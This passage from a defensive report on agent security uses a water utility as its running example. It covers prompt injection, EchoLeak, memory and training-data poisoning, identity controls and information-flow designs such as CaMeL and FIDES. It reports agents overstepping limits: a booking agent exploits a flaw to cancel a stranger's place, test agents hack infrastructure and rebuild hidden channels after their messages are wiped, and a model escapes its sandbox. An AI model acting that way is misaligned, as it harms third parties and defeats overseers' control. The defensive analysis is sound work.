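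Later models did much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack on Anthropic's browser agents succeeded in 129 test scenarios. In a broader Gray Swan test, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0 per cent, down from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. These results are impressive, but 129 scenarios is a fairly small number. Even if they were a random sample, zero successes would be consistent with a true rate as high as about 2.3 per cent, and attackers do not choose their targets at random.

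Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test included in the card. These tests cover attacks hidden in material that the agent reads, but not malicious requests that a dishonest employee might type directly. In the card's tests of agents without Anthropic's production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared.

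Comparing suppliers is harder. In June 2026, VentureBeat compared what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta disclose about prompt injection, and found that their disclosures differed in ways that prevent a quick comparison. A buyer can ask each supplier how often prompt injection succeeds, by type of tool and number of attempts, with and without safeguards. But the answer covers only one version of the model, and the utility's supplier can change the version.

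### Harm without an attacker

In August 2026 an Australian man asked his AI assistant to book a fitness class that had sold out. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), the agent found a security flaw in the gym's booking system and used it to book classes months beyond the normal limit, though PBS reported several weeks. The man then asked it to move him up a waiting list. The agent discovered that the system let customers cancel each other's reservations, and it removed a stranger from the list.

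The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) issued a statement about the incident the day after ABC News reported it. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the agent could not reverse it. ASD connected the incident with specification gaming, in which an agent finds a shortcut or loophole that technically achieves the objective but conflicts with the user's intent.

A conventional threat model of the gym's website should have caught the missing check, a failure of complete mediation that a hostile customer could have exploited for years. But this customer was not hostile and may not have had the skill to find the flaw. ASD now advises organisations with online services to consider that AI agents might find and exploit weaknesses "at speed and scale". The utility should add its customers' assistants to its threat model. If a customer asks an assistant for an earlier meter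 appointment and the booking page has the same flaw as the gym's, another customer may lose their appointment.

The utility's own agent could do the same kind of thing to other systems. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told PBS that agents may "go rogue" when they take actions that their instructions do not explicitly outline. That definition is too broad to be very useful in a threat model, because an agent takes unlisted actions whenever it plans its own work. For example, the maintenance agent looks up old repairs before opening an order, which no one told it to do and no one objects to. It is better to ask whether the person in charge would have approved the action and, if not, who would be harmed by it.

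More capable agents have gone further in tests. Axios reported that OpenAI's agents spent weeks exploiting the company's test infrastructure before they hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents exchanged credentials and attack methods by leaving messages for later agents. OpenAI staff accidentally wiped the messages while fixing an outage, and within two days the agents had found another way to communicate. These agents were running with reduced safeguards, so the incident is poor evidence of how often a commercial product would behave this way. But it shows that a threat model should include the agent itself as a possible attacker of the controls around it.

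In a milder case, Anthropic disclosed that an outside tester saw its model Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, to read files outside. The company rated the incident as low severity. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the later model as much less likely than other recent ones to take actions that are hard to reverse or to act outside its boundaries. This improvement in the model's behaviour leaves open how much anyone should rely on it.

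### Robust models or untrusted models

One approach focuses mainly on making the model resist attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an AI model that the company trained to attack its other models, so that OpenAI can find and fix weaknesses before release. OpenAI said that existing methods could not keep up as models improved, and that its latest models had already saturated the commonly used tests. The best argument for this approach is that attacks now succeed less often. The approach also works where nobody has written a rule, which matters for an agent whose tasks change constantly.

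*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues instead for treating the model as untrusted, and part of its argument is historical. Researchers spent years trying to make image-recognition models resist deceptive inputs, and attackers repeatedly got past their defences. According to the paper, the same pattern is appearing with LLMs, where attackers keep succeeding without substantially more effort.

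The recent figures make that last claim harder to defend. The success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5 to 2.0 per cent, so attackers probably do have to work harder, at least on that test. But the paper's main argument depends only on some attacks continuing to work, and The Decoder notes that OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

Outside controls also have a weakness, because they enforce only the policy that somebody wrote. The paper places the problem of stopping a model from making false statements or deceiving outside its scope. It accepts that robust models reduce the burden on other defences, and objects only to using them as the sole defence.

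Most of the remaining disagreement is about how much failure is acceptable, which depends on the action. The utility can tolerate an occasional needless work order, so a robust model may be enough protection there. The riskiest thing the agent can do is close a work order for a chemical dosing pump, and an attacker can keep trying until one attempt succeeds. The utility should therefore block that action with a control outside the model, even if the supplier reports an attack success rate of zero.

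### Analysing both causes together

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method from safety engineering that suits this problem because it does not begin with an attacker. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it to analyse accidents in which every part may work as designed but the parts interact badly. It has four steps:

1. The team lists the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the utility, one loss is unsafe drinking water, and one hazard is a dosing pump that runs without the repair it needs.
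2. The team draws who or what controls each part, and what information comes back. The supervisor directs the agent, the agent opens and closes orders, the orders direct a mechanic and the mechanic repairs the pump. Readings, emails and completion reports travel the other way.
3. For each control action, the team asks when it would be unsafe to take it, to fail to take it, to take it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
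4. The team looks for every way in which each unsafe action could come about.

An attacker is one possible cause in the fourth step, alongside bad instructions, missing information and plain mistakes. For the maintenance agent, part of the result might look like this:

| Unsafe action | Cause with an attacker | Cause without an attacker | Control outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closes a genuine order for a dosing pump | A false email reports that the repair is finished | The agent's instructions stress a short backlog | The work-order system requires the mechanic's own completion record |
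| Fails to open an order for a failing pump | An email describes the high readings as a test | The model overlooks the fault in a long email thread | An ordinary program opens an order when the bearing temperature passes a limit |
| Opens the order too late | A flood of fake fault reports hides the real one | The agent waits for a contractor to reply | A timer alerts staff to any fault report left undecided for a day |
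| Copies a gate code into an order that contractors can read | An email asks for the code "for site access" | The agent includes the whole email thread to be helpful | The work-order system rejects text that contains a current gate code |

Each control works against both causes, so the utility does not have to guess which is more likely. But the controls need the same scrutiny as the agent. If the agent's account can write completion records, a false email could lead the agent to create the record and then close the order. The last control is the weakest because it would miss a code written out in words.

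The method takes time, and it covers only the actions the team thinks to list. That is manageable for an agent with five tools and narrow duties. But an agent with a command line can do almost anything the computer allows, and no team could fill in a table for all of it. The utility would have to restrict what the agent can do before the analysis could be nearly complete.

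## Giving agents identities and limited permissions

Most organisations manage employee accounts and service accounts. An employee's account opens when the personnel department reports a new hire and closes when it reports a departure. The employee logs in with a password and usually a code from a phone, and the permissions depend on the job. A service account belongs to a program, such as one that copies a water utility's pump readings into a report every night. The program runs unattended, so it presents a stored key instead. Administrators accept this because the program does the same thing every night and needs only a short, fixed list of permissions.

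An agent fits neither the arrangement for human users nor the one for service accounts. It has no phone to receive a login code and no departure date, and it may run for three minutes or as twenty copies at once. It also lacks the fixed routine that makes a service account tolerable. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that in most software, programmers largely set the sequence of actions in advance, whereas an agent can decide on its sequence while it runs.

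Organisations tend to settle the question by accident, as the utility did when its maintenance agent inherited an old reporting program's account.

### Borrowed logins and permanent keys

NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, lists shortcuts that people take with agents. Some people give an agent their own username and password, so nobody can tell from the logs whether the person or the agent did something. Others run the agent on their own computer under their own account, which has much the same effect and also gives the agent access to everything they can access.

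Developers often give an agent a long-lived key to an outside service. Anyone who holds the key can use it, and it usually gives access to the whole service. People also leave copies of it in settings files and logs, where others can read them.

Fisher and Galluzzo call the sharing of logins a "common pattern". They may well be right, but they give no figures, and the claim is an informed impression based on public comments and on conversations with people in the field, some of whom have something to sell. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises the replies to a separate NIST request. Okta, which sells identity software, wanted agents to have "first-class digital identities", and GoDaddy, which sells internet domain names, proposed a naming service for agents based on domains.

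### Six steps for the maintenance agent

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a long list of identity controls, and NIST's post supports several of them. At the utility, the main ones would work like this:

1. IT gives the agent an account that nothing else uses, with its own cryptographic key, and closes the old reporting account. The agent and the work-order system each prove their identity to the other, so a fake server cannot pose as the real one.
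2. IT enters the account in the registry of agents, so that other systems will accept it, and ties it to a role: search the maintenance mail, read the plant data, open work orders.
3. The agent stops using permanent keys. A login service issues it a token, a signed digital pass that expires when the job ends, so a thief who finds the token in a log the next day gains nothing. For a high-impact action, the agent needs a separate credential issued at that moment. The software around the model should hold these tokens, because injected text could make the model print anything it has seen.
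4. The work-order system checks each call with a central policy service. In one of the guidance's invented scenarios, a customer-support agent keeps relying on permissions checked earlier. An attacker who takes over its scheduling add-on can therefore use sensitive account functions, then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.
5. When a supervisor asks about pump 4, the system records who asked, which permissions the agent received for the task and when they expire. It can then check the supervisor's rights as well as the agent's.
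6. The agent cannot edit its own role, and it cannot pass permissions to another agent without an expiry time and a record. Otherwise an injected prompt could widen its permissions, much as one changed Amp's settings.

The fifth step is easy to skip because everything seems to work without it. The guidance describes a hypothetical dishonest employee who asks a patching agent to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs". The employee is not in the IT group that is allowed to delete the logs, but the agent deletes them because its own permissions allow it. The system would have blocked the deletion if it had allowed only actions that both the employee and the agent were permitted to take.

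A drawback of these steps is that the agent stops if the policy service fails. The utility can accept that because staff can go back to reading the mail themselves.

### The purchasing agent, control by control

The guidance's scenario of a purchasing agent is useful for testing these steps because the attack has several stages, and different controls interrupt it at each one. The company wants its agent to approve purchases and deal with suppliers without delays. The attacker uses the agent as a confused deputy, without ever breaking into it.

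| What happens | Control that would interrupt it | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| The company gives the agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts | A narrow role in the registry, with no power to change contracts | Bad payments that fall within the role |
| The company never reviews that access, and other agents come to trust whatever the agent produces | Delegation that expires unless somebody renews it | An attack before the expiry date |
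| An attacker takes over a minor tool and gains the agent's privileges | A separate identity and short-lived credentials for the tool | Any request the tool may normally send to the agent |
| Crafted requests make the agent change contracts and approve payments | A check on each call against the rights of whoever started the request | A request forged in the name of someone who may approve payments |
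| The logs show only a trusted account, so nobody is alerted | A record showing that the payment began with the minor tool | The payment itself, though staff would trace it sooner |

How much protection the check on each call provides depends on what it tests. If the finance system checks only whether the purchasing agent may approve payments, it will allow every approval request from that agent, including those made by an attacker through the agent.

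Banning the agent from changing its own rights would have made no difference here, because it already had every right the attacker wanted. The ban would matter only once the company narrowed the role, since an attacker's obvious next move would be to widen it again. The narrow role is probably the most worthwhile of these controls, because it is in place before an attack and limits the damage without anyone having to spot a suspicious request.

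### Least privilege when the task is a sentence

Even a narrow role has to cover everything the agent might need over a year, which is far more than it needs for any one request. Least privilege would mean setting permissions for each task, and an agent's task isn't known until someone types a sentence describing it.

A short request can leave much unsaid about what an agent is allowed to do. In an example from *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, a user asks a browser agent to comment on GitLab issue 745 "that we're done". The user mentions only the comment, so some program has to work out, before the agent starts, that the agent may also open the issue's page but may not touch anything else in GitLab or the browser session.

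If that program is a language model, it can guess wrongly. It can also be attacked once it has to read anything beyond the user's sentence. When the user asks for a summary of the issue, the agent's context already contains the issue page, which anyone with access to the project may have written on. The page may also say that issue 745 depends on another issue, which a helpful agent would then try to open.

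The paper proposes that researchers develop policy languages precise enough for software to analyse. A program could then work out how a new permission would change an agent's total access before the system grants that permission. The paper does not offer a finished method for doing this.

Until there is one, the utility could set permissions at two levels. IT staff would set a fixed upper limit by hand, which would bar the maintenance agent from closing work orders. Within that limit, software would narrow the permissions for each request. If a supervisor asked "Does pump 4 need attention?", the software would let the agent search mail, see the readings for pump 4 and create one work order for that pump. The agent would fail if these permissions were too narrow, and the supervisor would have to ask again. Even if they were too broad, the agent still could not close an order. An employee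 who wanted duplicate orders closed would have to do it personally, which is a minor inconvenience.

### Harmless permissions that add up

The reviews described so far examine one agent at a time. Parisel (2026) argues in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* that such reviews miss what happens when agents influence each other. One agent may write a file that another reads and acts on. An agent with no access to sensitive data may still be able to approve access for others. Parisel therefore wants organisations to limit each agent's autonomy, which in this theory covers its own permissions plus those of every agent it can influence.

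The theory begins by drawing the organisation as a tree, with the whole organisation at the top, departments below it and individual resources at the ends. The distance between two permissions *a* and *b* on different resources is

d(a, b) = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

where D is the depth of the lowest branch that contains both resources, counting the top as 0. F is a multiplier between 1 and 2, set by the more sensitive of the two. Two permissions on the same resource have a distance of zero.

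Agents can influence each other if they can exchange messages, and one agent can influence another by writing something that the other reads. The theory draws a link between them if the largest distance between the relevant permissions reaches a threshold, θ. An agent's effective autonomy is its own permissions plus those of all the agents it can reach by following links. A system satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions:

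- No agent's effective autonomy contains two permissions further apart than a set budget, τ.
- The organisation's policy explicitly allows every link.
- No agents can "collude". They can if one influences another and either controls the other's access, or if linked agents can reach areas that the organisation wants to keep apart.

Suppose the work-order vendor's new assistant plans when pumps go out of service. The utility's tree has two branches, Office and Plant. The maintenance agent reads mail and opens work orders, both under Office. The assistant reads pump status and edits the outage schedule, both under Plant. In this example, every resource has an F of 1.75, the paper's value for a software signing key, and the settings are the paper's samples, θ = 0.21875 and τ = 0.5.

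Each agent's two permissions share a branch at depth 1, so the distance between them is 1.75 × 2⁻³, or 0.21875, which is well within the budget. If the agents can message each other, both exceed the budget, because the mailbox and the outage schedule share only the top of the tree and the distance between them is 1.75 × 2⁻¹, or 0.875. A stranger's email could then lead the maintenance agent to send a message that makes the assistant take a dosing pump out of service, and someone reviewing either account alone would find nothing wrong.

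### Whether the theory is usable

The theory fits that example unusually well because the agents communicate directly. If the assistant instead reads the maintenance agent's work orders, it holds one permission under Office and others under Plant, so it exceeds the budget on its own.

This is true in general, and it follows from Parisel's proof about the distance measure. The distance between two resources is never greater than the larger of their distances to any third resource. Two agents that interact through a shared file both have a permission on that file, so if each is within the budget alone, the pair must be too. For agents that share only files, checking their combined permissions against the budget therefore finds nothing that checking each agent separately would miss. In the paper's worked example, ten invented agents interact only through shared resources, and the two that exceed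 the budget after their permissions combine already exceeded it alone. The other two conditions have to catch any other problems.

The links also have a gap, because for a shared file the theory compares what one agent writes with what the other reads, and ignores what the other can change. If the assistant could read work orders and edit the outage schedule, but not read any plant data, the score for the maintenance agent's influence would be zero and the diagram would show no link. The assistant would still exceed its own budget, but nobody would see that a stranger's email could affect the pump through it.

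Parisel acknowledges two further limits, which matter a great deal to a water utility. The measure does not distinguish between operations on the same resource, so reading a work order and closing it are zero distance apart, even though closing a genuine order is the most dangerous thing the maintenance agent can do. The sensitivity labels also cover confidentiality and integrity but not availability or physical safety.

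With 50 agents and 40 permissions each, the calculation needs at most about 3.9 million comparisons, which is very little work for a computer. Preparing the input takes more effort. Staff have to draw the tree, label the resources, record which approvals unlock what, list the areas to keep apart and choose both θ and τ. Parisel leaves evaluating those settings to future work, so a utility has no evidence that 0.5 is a better budget than 0.3.

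A small utility does not need to run the full procedure. It can do the useful part on a sheet of paper. Staff list every pair of agents in which one can message the other or write something the other reads. For each pair, they ask what the worst possible message could make the receiving agent do, and a named person either accepts the link or removes it. Another good rule, from one of Parisel's cases, is that an agent that requests something should not write the evidence another agent uses to approve it.

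### What a digital pass can express

Most of the technical standards for these controls predate agents. The best known is OAuth, which lets an app receive a token with limited rights instead of your password, for example when you allow it to see your calendar. The Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools, uses OAuth as its main method of authorisation.

Workload identity, by contrast, proves which program is running. The best-known framework is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), which issues each program a cryptographic identity, much as a company issues staff badges. Several newer or supporting standards fill gaps that these two leave.

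| Standard | What it can express | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 | This agent may use this service in these broad ways | Fine detail: one permission to "write work orders" may cover both opening and closing them |
| Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension | This agent may open one order, for pump 4 | What prompted the agent to ask |
| SPIFFE | This is the genuine maintenance agent | What the agent may do, and for whom |
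| Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession | The sender of this token also holds the matching key, so a stolen token alone is useless | Misuse by the rightful agent |
| Transaction Tokens, still in development | Who started a chain of requests, with rights that shrink at each handover | Whether the request at the start was honest |
| SCIM, for managing accounts across systems | Create, change or remove this agent's account everywhere | Logging in and permissions |

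With these, the utility could build most of the six steps today. But no combination of them shows whether the agent is following the supervisor's request or a sentence in a contractor's email. After a successful prompt injection, the right agent presents a valid token for an action within its role, and every check passes. Identity controls limit what the attacker gets and help staff trace the attack afterwards. Stopping the attack would require tracking where the text came from, for example by labelling data.

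### NIST's agent identity project

NIST is trying to turn these standards into instructions that an ordinary organisation can follow. In February 2026, its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposes a demonstration project that would build working examples from commercial products and produce a practice guide.

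Much of the paper consists of unsettled questions. Should an agent's identity last, or change with each task? How can an organisation apply least privilege when it cannot fully predict what the agent will need to do? If an agent combines data from several sources, how sensitive is the result, and may the person who asked see it? The last problem would be familiar to the utility. A contractor may know one pump's repair dates and another's location, but a full list of weak points across the network would be more sensitive.

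The paper's possible use cases are office productivity, security work and software development, none of which involves industrial equipment. The paper also leaves out agents from outside the organisation, at least at first.

Galluzzo (2026) reported over 600 formal responses in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the listing for a conference session on 10 November, but still described the demonstration project as "planned". NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of the comments and an online resource hub. NIST now takes feedback continuously instead of in fixed periods. The posts by Fisher and Galluzzo in August and by Booth in October are the first two in a series. The promised guide has not yet been published.

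On 15 September, NIST (2026) published its final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. The guidelines cover tokens in general, and the utility can use them now for the third step.

The underlying standards are also changing. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, discussed agents at its recent meeting in San Francisco. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, described sessions on OAuth, workload identity and tracing what agents do with delegated authority. She found much of the discussion familiar, since standards groups have worked on delegation and accountability for decades. She asked what identifying an agent means for the person behind it. A record that ties every action to the supervisor who asked for it helps investigators, but it also logs that supervisor's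 working day in detail.

Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that the government had no unified system for identifying AI agents across its agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

Customers' agents are the hardest case. If a customer gives an assistant the password to the utility's website, the utility may be unable to tell the assistant from the customer. Fisher and Galluzzo say work on separate credentials for such agents is at an early stage. The booking page therefore has to check every change against that customer's rights, whether a person or a program sent the request.

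## Protecting the stored data that agents read and write

The water utility already protects its document store with the usual controls. Encryption makes a stolen disk unreadable. Access lists specify who may open each folder, and nightly backups let staff recover deleted files. Integrity checks reveal any change to a file by comparing its digital fingerprint (a short code calculated from its contents) with an earlier one. Data-loss prevention software scans outgoing messages for data such as bank card numbers and blocks messages that contain it.

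The utility still needs all of this when its maintenance agent starts using the store. But these measures rest on the assumption that a stored file does nothing by itself. A mechanic who found the sentence "email the site plans to this address" in a pump manual would think it odd and carry on with the repair, whereas the agent might send the plans. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the store decrypts the manual for any permitted reader. The fingerprint will still match if the sentence was already in the manual when it arrived.

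They also assume that permitted readers will be careful with what they read. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes access control as a "gate" that controls whether an agent may have some data, but not what the agent does with it afterwards. Data-loss prevention covers part of that gap, and the Australian Signals Directorate recommends tuning it to agents' behaviour. But it works best on data with a fixed format. An agent can describe a site plan in its own words, and no pattern would match the description.

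### Documents fetched at run time

Many agents use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which search software finds passages related to the request and adds them to the model's input. This keeps answers up to date, but it also lets anyone who can add a document to the searched data add text to the model's input.

The best-known attack of this kind is EchoLeak, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an employee's email and files. The security company Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it in May, and the details became public in June. The paper *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack worked. An outsider emails an employee text that contains instructions for the assistant. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, its search retrieves the email along with internal files. The instructions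 cause Copilot to include an image in its answer, with confidential details in the image's web address. The employee's app loads the image automatically, which sends the details to the attacker even if the employee clicks nothing.

Microsoft had several defences, and the attack got past all of them. The filter for injected prompts missed the email because the email was worded as a request to a person. Another filter removed external links but missed those written in a less common format. The app blocked images from unknown sites, so the attack sent its request through a Microsoft service that the app trusted. The access lists worked as intended, since Copilot read only what the employee was allowed to read.

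Microsoft knew of no case in which anyone had used the flaw against customers. It rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on a ChatGPT research tool connected to Gmail. ShadowLeak sent data out from the AI company's servers, so the victim's employer might have found no trace on its own computers.

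Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping outsiders' text apart from internal documents in the model's input. The maintenance agent has to read contractors' email but rarely needs site plans, so the utility could block access to the plans in any run in which the agent has read outside email.

A document can also do harm without containing any instructions, which Kim and colleagues call malicious data injection. For example, a forged manual might specify the wrong grease for a bearing, and a filter that looks for commands would miss it. Ordinary document control is a better defence, because only named staff may add manuals and each manual has a known source.

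### Long-term memory

An agent's memory is riskier in one respect, because the agent itself writes to it. ChatGPT's Mac app stored facts about the user for later conversations. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how a malicious document or web page could plant an instruction in this memory that made the app send all the user's later conversations to the attacker. Closing the page did not stop this, because the app had saved the instruction and treated it as one of the user's own preferences.

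The ChatGPT case suggests that memory poisoning is more practical than Kim and colleagues imply, since the attacker only needed the app to save something to its memory. They list memory poisoning among the attacks by people who already have access to an agent's internal parts, which they consider less practical than attacks from outside.

A stranger might email the utility to say that the high readings from dosing pump 2 come from a faulty sensor and can be ignored. If the agent saves this claim in a note, the note remains when staff delete the email as spam a week later. Agents often retrieve notes by similarity of meaning, so it is hard to predict which requests will cause the agent to retrieve this one.

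The utility should first ask whether the agent needs a memory at all. For example, the agent's note that a mechanic replaced a bearing in March duplicates the repair history, which mechanics write themselves. If it does need one, the utility could record the source of every note, so that deleting an email also deletes any notes based on it. It could also require staff to confirm notes taken from outside email.

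### Training data

An attacker can also tamper with the text a model learns from. Researchers used to assume that this required controlling a fixed percentage of the training text, which would be impractical for large models. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) by training 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

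The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document began normally, then contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. A poisoned model would produce gibberish after the trigger but otherwise behave normally, so ordinary testing could easily miss the problem. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked for every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

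The figure of 250 may not apply to every model or planted behaviour. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and leading commercial models are probably much larger than the ones in the study. In a smaller experiment with a different planted behaviour, further training on clean text weakened the effect. But when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model, meaning that they trained it further on a smaller collection, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data.

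That case is most relevant to the utility, which might want to fine-tune a model on its old work orders. A contractor who files five completion reports a week writes 250 in a year, and fingerprints would only confirm that the reports had not changed since they were filed. Letting the agent search the old orders is safer because access lists still apply and staff can delete a bad record, which is hard to remove from a trained model.

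### Passwords and keys

Organisations normally keep API keys and other login secrets in a vault, a program that releases each one only to the software that needs it. But copies also end up in manuals and old emails. In three of the eleven attacks described earlier, programming agents found and leaked secrets they had access to.

As with tokens, the software around the model should hold these keys and attach them to tool calls. The utility also needs to search its documents for stray copies before the agent searches them. A gate code in a ten-year-old contract was fairly safe while nobody read the contract, but an agent's search can find it in a second. Staff should change any code or key they find, because deleting the text won't protect it if someone has already copied it.

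### Following data after it leaves the store

Information flow control, which dates from the 1970s, means labelling data and enforcing rules about where it may go after someone has read it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this to agents by labelling each piece of data to show whether it is trusted and who may read it.

Suppose the utility lets the maintenance agent search the document store and send email. A contractor writes about a leak near pump 4 and asks which valve would isolate it. The agent finds the plant diagram and starts to draft an answer:

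1. The mail tool labels the email untrusted. Its permitted readers are the sender and recipients: the contractor, the supervisor and the mechanic.
2. The document store labels the diagram trusted. Its permitted readers are the supervisor, the mechanic and the plant engineer.
3. The draft uses both sources, so it gets the stricter version of each label. It is untrusted because the email is. Only people on both lists may read it, which leaves the supervisor and the mechanic.
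4. Before any tool runs, a program outside the model compares these labels with the rules.

Under the rules in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), an agent may send data if every recipient is a permitted reader, or if only trusted text influenced the decision to send it. Other actions with real consequences always require a decision based on trusted text.

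| What the agent tries to do | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Email the draft to the mechanic | Allowed | The mechanic may read both sources |
| Email the draft to the contractor | Blocked | The contractor may not read the diagram, and an untrusted email prompted the message |
| Open a work order for the leak | Blocked unless a person approves | An untrusted email prompted the order |

The contractor's question may be innocent, but the program does not have to determine whether it is. If the supervisor had asked the agent to send the diagram to the contractor before the agent had read any email, the rules would have allowed it.

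Labels do not stop every leak. If the agent replies to the contractor only when the diagram shows a certain valve, the reply reveals that the diagram shows that valve. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because a rule strict enough to close it would block most useful work.

### Why labels spread

The last row of the table is a serious problem because the agent's main job is to open work orders after reading contractors' email. An ordinary program can often avoid this problem. A spreadsheet's column total, for example, depends only on that column. In a language model, any word in the input may affect any word in the output, so *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concludes that, for now, the output has to carry the labels of everything the model received.

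If each output inherited the labels of everything the agent had read, then within a few hours all of its output would be labelled untrusted, and there might be nobody with permission to read all of its sources. This is called label explosion. Researchers are trying to measure which inputs influenced an output, for instance by removing one and running the model again, but the paper treats this as an unsolved problem.

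The research systems CaMeL and FIDES avoid much of the difficulty by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. Both build on Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to have one model plan the work and a second model, which has no access to sensitive tools, read untrusted text.

In CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, the planning model writes its program from only the user's request and descriptions of the tools. Suppose the supervisor says, "If the contractor's latest email reports a fault in pump 4, open an order." The program would fetch the email, have the reading model answer yes or no, and open an order for pump 4 if the answer is yes. The program is run by ordinary software, which, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks these records whenever the program calls a tool. A malicious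 email could cause a wrong answer and a needless order, but it could not close a different order because the program has no step for that.

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planning model work one step at a time. When a tool returns text that would tighten the agent's labels, FIDES stores the text and gives the planning model only a name for it. The model can pass the text to another tool unread, or open it and accept the tighter labels. FIDES can also restrict the reading model's answer to yes or no. That answer still depends on untrusted text, but it is too short to contain an instruction, so the rules may allow the agent to act on it.

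### What the protection costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks, using the 2024 model GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each agent completed when not under attack.

| Type of task | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with labels and rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
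| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack messaging | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

When the researchers attacked the agents, 152 injections succeeded against the ordinary agent and none against either agent with rules. However, adding labels and rules to an ordinary agent halved its success at office work, largely because the labels spread. FIDES recovered some of that loss. It did badly at travel tasks because GPT-4o was poor at handling text it could not see, and a stronger model, o1, raised the result from 41 to 68 per cent. Banking and messaging are harder to fix because more than 40 per cent of those tasks depend on the content of untrusted text, such as following instructions in a file, and the rules block many of them by design.

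The most relevant test of CaMeL for a utility is *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), which ran groups of agents on 112 industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Most failures occurred because the agent had fixed its plan before seeing the data. In some cases an agent could not find readings for the requested machine or dates and returned similar ones, and the program continued with the wrong data. The researchers had switched off the rules about where data may go, so the full system would probably lower the success rate further.

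CaMeL did much worse in other tests. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded but that it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. *MetaPermit* (2026) suggests one reason is that the model often failed to write a complete program, which a more capable model might manage. In its test, CaMeL stopped the attack but failed the task in 5,581 cases, and the agent had made at most two tool calls in 4,706 of those. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) found that CaMeL blocked every attack with its rules on but completed far fewer tasks. With the rules off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one of the models.

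Kolluri and colleagues object to the usual comparison because an unprotected agent's high score assumes that somebody is always there to approve its important actions, and most companies would require that approval. Without any approvals, an ordinary agent using o3-mini completed 24.3 per cent of the AgentDojo tasks, and FIDES completed 50.1 per cent. An improved version of FIDES, which gave the planning model information about the labels and rules, completed 59.1 per cent.

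This is a fair point for an agent that can move money or close work orders. It matters less for one that only drafts summaries for the supervisor, where the added security may not justify the extra failed tasks. Neither system can safely handle a request such as "do whatever the contractor's email says", because the user has asked the agent to take instructions from an untrusted source, so the supervisor should read that email personally.

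### When labels get lost

Labels only work if they stay with the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that labels can be lost when data passes between agents, even when CaMeL protects each agent. They asked a group of three agents to summarise job applications from a database that contained a hidden instruction, and to send the summary to a colleague. The coordinating agent handled the summary as untrusted data, but then pasted it into a request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

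The researchers fixed this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data. In a larger set of tests, the average attack success rate was 12.9 per cent without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent and zero with separate channels.

A data store can lose labels in the same way. The maintenance agent may copy a sentence from a contractor's email into a work order, then read it a month later as part of the utility's own records. The work-order system needs a field that shows whether text came from outside the utility, and ordinary software should fill it in. Until every record has this field filled in, agents should treat records without it as untrusted.

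### Changes and deletions

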